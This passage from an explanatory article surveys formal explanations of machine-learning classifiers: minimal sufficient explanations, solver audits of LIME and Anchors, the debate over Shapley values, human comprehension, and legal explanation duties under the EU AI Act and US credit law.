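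Seeing several explanations can be useful. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) points out that the reasons for a fair decision can sometimes prove that the classifier is biased. Suppose a network also receives each loan applicant's sex, recorded as one of two values, and an approval has two minimal explanations, {credit} and {income, sex}. Credit alone guarantees this approval, so the applicant's sex made no difference. But {income, sex} is minimal, so income alone isn't enough, and the network must reject someone with the same income. That person must be recorded as the other sex, and changing only that record would get them the loan, so the network is biased.

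When there are too many explanations to read, researchers condense them into a score for each feature. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) describes formal feature attribution, which is usually the share of minimal explanations that contain the feature. For A, this share is ½ for income, debt and credit, which doesn't show that credit is enough by itself. The Responsibility index in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the feature. For A, it is 1 for credit and ½ for income and debt.

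### Auditing explanations that rely on sampling

Formal methods can also test explanations from other sources. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, took explanations from LIME and Anchors and used a solver to look for counterexamples anywhere in the input space. The models were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The table shows how many explanations had a counterexample:

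| Dataset | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% |

In a small example with animals, Anchors explained that a model classified a pit viper as a reptile because it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the data also has none of these, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

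However, a single counterexample is a harsh test for Anchors, because its rules only have to hold for most inputs. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues therefore measured how often the rules fail. They translated small binarized networks into logical formulas and estimated how many inputs satisfy each rule, and how many of those inputs get the predicted class.

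Anchors reported an average precision above 0.99 for 300 decisions from each of three datasets. The average gap between the reported precision and the precision found by counting was 0.13 for Lending, 0.25 for Recidivism and 0.34 for Adult. A rule with a reported precision of 0.99 and a gap of 0.34 is right only about 65% of the time. When Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs that differ from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule, the gaps fell to 0.08 for Lending, 0.21 for Recidivism and 0.20 for Adult.

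These counts give every combination of values the same weight, including combinations that never occur, whereas Anchors samples from its own distribution. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of inputs rather than from poor estimates. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that this choice matters a great deal. They checked how many explanations of binarized networks were correct, first over all inputs and then only over inputs that fit their rules:

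| Method | Correct over all inputs | Correct over inputs that fit the rules |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 8% | 48% |
| Anchors | 7% | 70% |
| SHAP | 59% | 95% |

About two thirds of Anchors' failures disappear once impossible inputs are excluded. SHAP's lead is worth treating with some caution because, for LIME and SHAP, the researchers kept every feature whose weight supported the decision, and a longer list is more likely to be sufficient. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained features that a solver could remove while keeping the explanation correct.

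### The dispute over Shapley values

The audits test whether a set of features is sufficient. Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, instead divide the output among the features, and researchers dispute whether even exact values measure importance well. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that they do not. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. Ranking features by Shapley value can put an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

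Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features, each 0 or 1. The model's outputs are:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both features are 1, so the output is 1. The value of x₁ guarantees this output, and x₂ is irrelevant. To compute the Shapley values, we start from the average of all four outputs, 0.75, and reveal the features in each order:

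- **x₁ first:** the average rises from 0.75 to 1, and revealing x₂ then changes nothing.
- **x₂ first:** the average rises from 0.75 to 1.25, and revealing x₁ then lowers it to 1.

The two changes for x₁ are +0.25 and −0.25, so its Shapley value is 0 even though it determines the output. For x₂ they are 0 and +0.5, so this irrelevant feature has a Shapley value of 0.25.

The critics have since extended this result. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists the ways exact values can mislead. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) notes that the first evidence came from enumerating small functions, which is impractical beyond a few features. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, find further cases in models with more than two classes or with features that can take more than two values. *SHAP scores fail pervasively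 even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score. These results show that such models exist, but not how common they are among trained neural networks.

One could reply that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that irrelevant features shouldn't count as important, because nobody needs to change one to reverse the decision. That reason is true, but it follows from the link between sufficient explanations and flipping sets, so it restates what relevance means without showing that relevance is what people want to know.

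Shapley values do measure something coherent, which is how much learning a feature's value changes the expected output. For someone who doesn't yet know x₁, learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains that users of Shapley values disagree about how to average over unknown features. Treating the features as independent gives a score of zero to any feature the model doesn't use, but it includes impossible combinations of values. Accounting for correlations avoids those combinations, but it can give an unused feature a nonzero score. Neither choice helps in the example, because its features are independent and the model does use x₂.

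The critique therefore refutes the view that a high score means the feature settled this decision, but not the use of Shapley values to measure average contribution. The two readings often agree. For example, if we count approval as 1 and rejection as 0, and average over all possible applicants, A's exact values are 0.29 for credit, 0.16 for income and 0.12 for debt. Credit has the highest value and is also the only feature that is sufficient by itself.

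*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws entirely to the function v(S), the average output when the features in S are known. The critics instead set v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient explanation and to 0 if it isn't. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) connects this change to the Shapley–Shubik index, a 1954 measure of voting power. A feature's score is the share of all possible orders of adding the features in which adding it completes a sufficient set. In the two-feature example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. For A, credit completes the set in four of the six orders, and income and debt do so in one each, so the scores are ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙.

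The repaired scores are 0 for irrelevant features, but computing each v(S) now requires deciding whether S is sufficient, which is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. The scores also depend on the region. If A's features can only change by less than 0.267, the empty set is sufficient and every feature scores 0. A set that leads to approval for 99% of inputs also gets the same value as one that makes no difference.

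### Do people understand them?

An explanation also has to make sense to the person who receives it. Yu and colleagues define interpretability as conciseness and describe shorter explanations as "presumably easier to interpret by humans". Length is easy to measure, but even the shortest possible explanation can be confusing, as the vote against the proposal was. The user study of Anchors gives some evidence for short rules, but those rules were not proven.

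Formal notation can be much harder to use. In 2023, Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann gave 62 people constraints written in signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must be true at which times. The participants judged whether the constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. On average they were right 45% of the time. They tended to accept constraints as adequate, which made them worse at spotting inadequate ones, and those who already knew formal methods were often overconfident.

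These constraints governed an agent's behaviour, not a classifier's decision, so the 45% doesn't apply directly to sufficient explanations. The experiment is still good evidence that an exact meaning doesn't make a formula easy to understand. A direct test would be to show people a proven explanation and ask them which other applicants the network approves. It should include applicants outside the region, because a reader who overlooks the region will trust the guarantee where it doesn't apply.

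### What the proof leaves out

A reader who fully understands the explanation learns only about the network, not whether its decision was right. An explanation of the mortgage network's decisions, for example, would not show that it mostly rejected people who would have repaid.

A proof also treats the trained weights as given, so it can't show why training produced them. A verifier might prove that the word "Posting" is enough for a text classifier to choose "atheism", but finding out why the classifier learned this requires examining the training data.

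Finally, a correction changes some inputs and holds the rest fixed, which people often can't do. Applicant B would get the loan by lowering debt from 0.4 to 0.19. Suppose B raises the money by selling a flat that brought in rent, and income falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The score is then 0.4 − 0.19 − 0.3 = −0.09, and the network rejects B again. The correction was valid, but predicting the result of acting on it requires a causal model of B's finances, which the network doesn't contain. Background rules help only if they describe the effects of actions. A rule that two features usually go together doesn't show that changing one will change the other.

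### Legal duties to explain

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act sets a legal standard for explaining certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

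This wording doesn't require a proof, and a proof alone wouldn't satisfy it. A sufficient explanation might identify the main elements, but it can't describe the system's role, such as whether an employee reviewed the score and could overrule it. For B, it wouldn't narrow down the elements, because it would have to contain all three features.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant how to request them. According to the regulation's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Minimal explanations are often longer than that. In the first experiments, they contained 60% of the features on average. At that rate, an explanation for the mortgage network would contain about 13 of its 21 features.

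The commentary doesn't prescribe a way to choose the reasons. One method it describes compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and picks the factors where the applicant fell furthest short. This resembles a Shapley value with a reference point more than a sufficient explanation. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it could tell B that debt was too high for B's income without adding that any debt below 0.2 would have been low enough.
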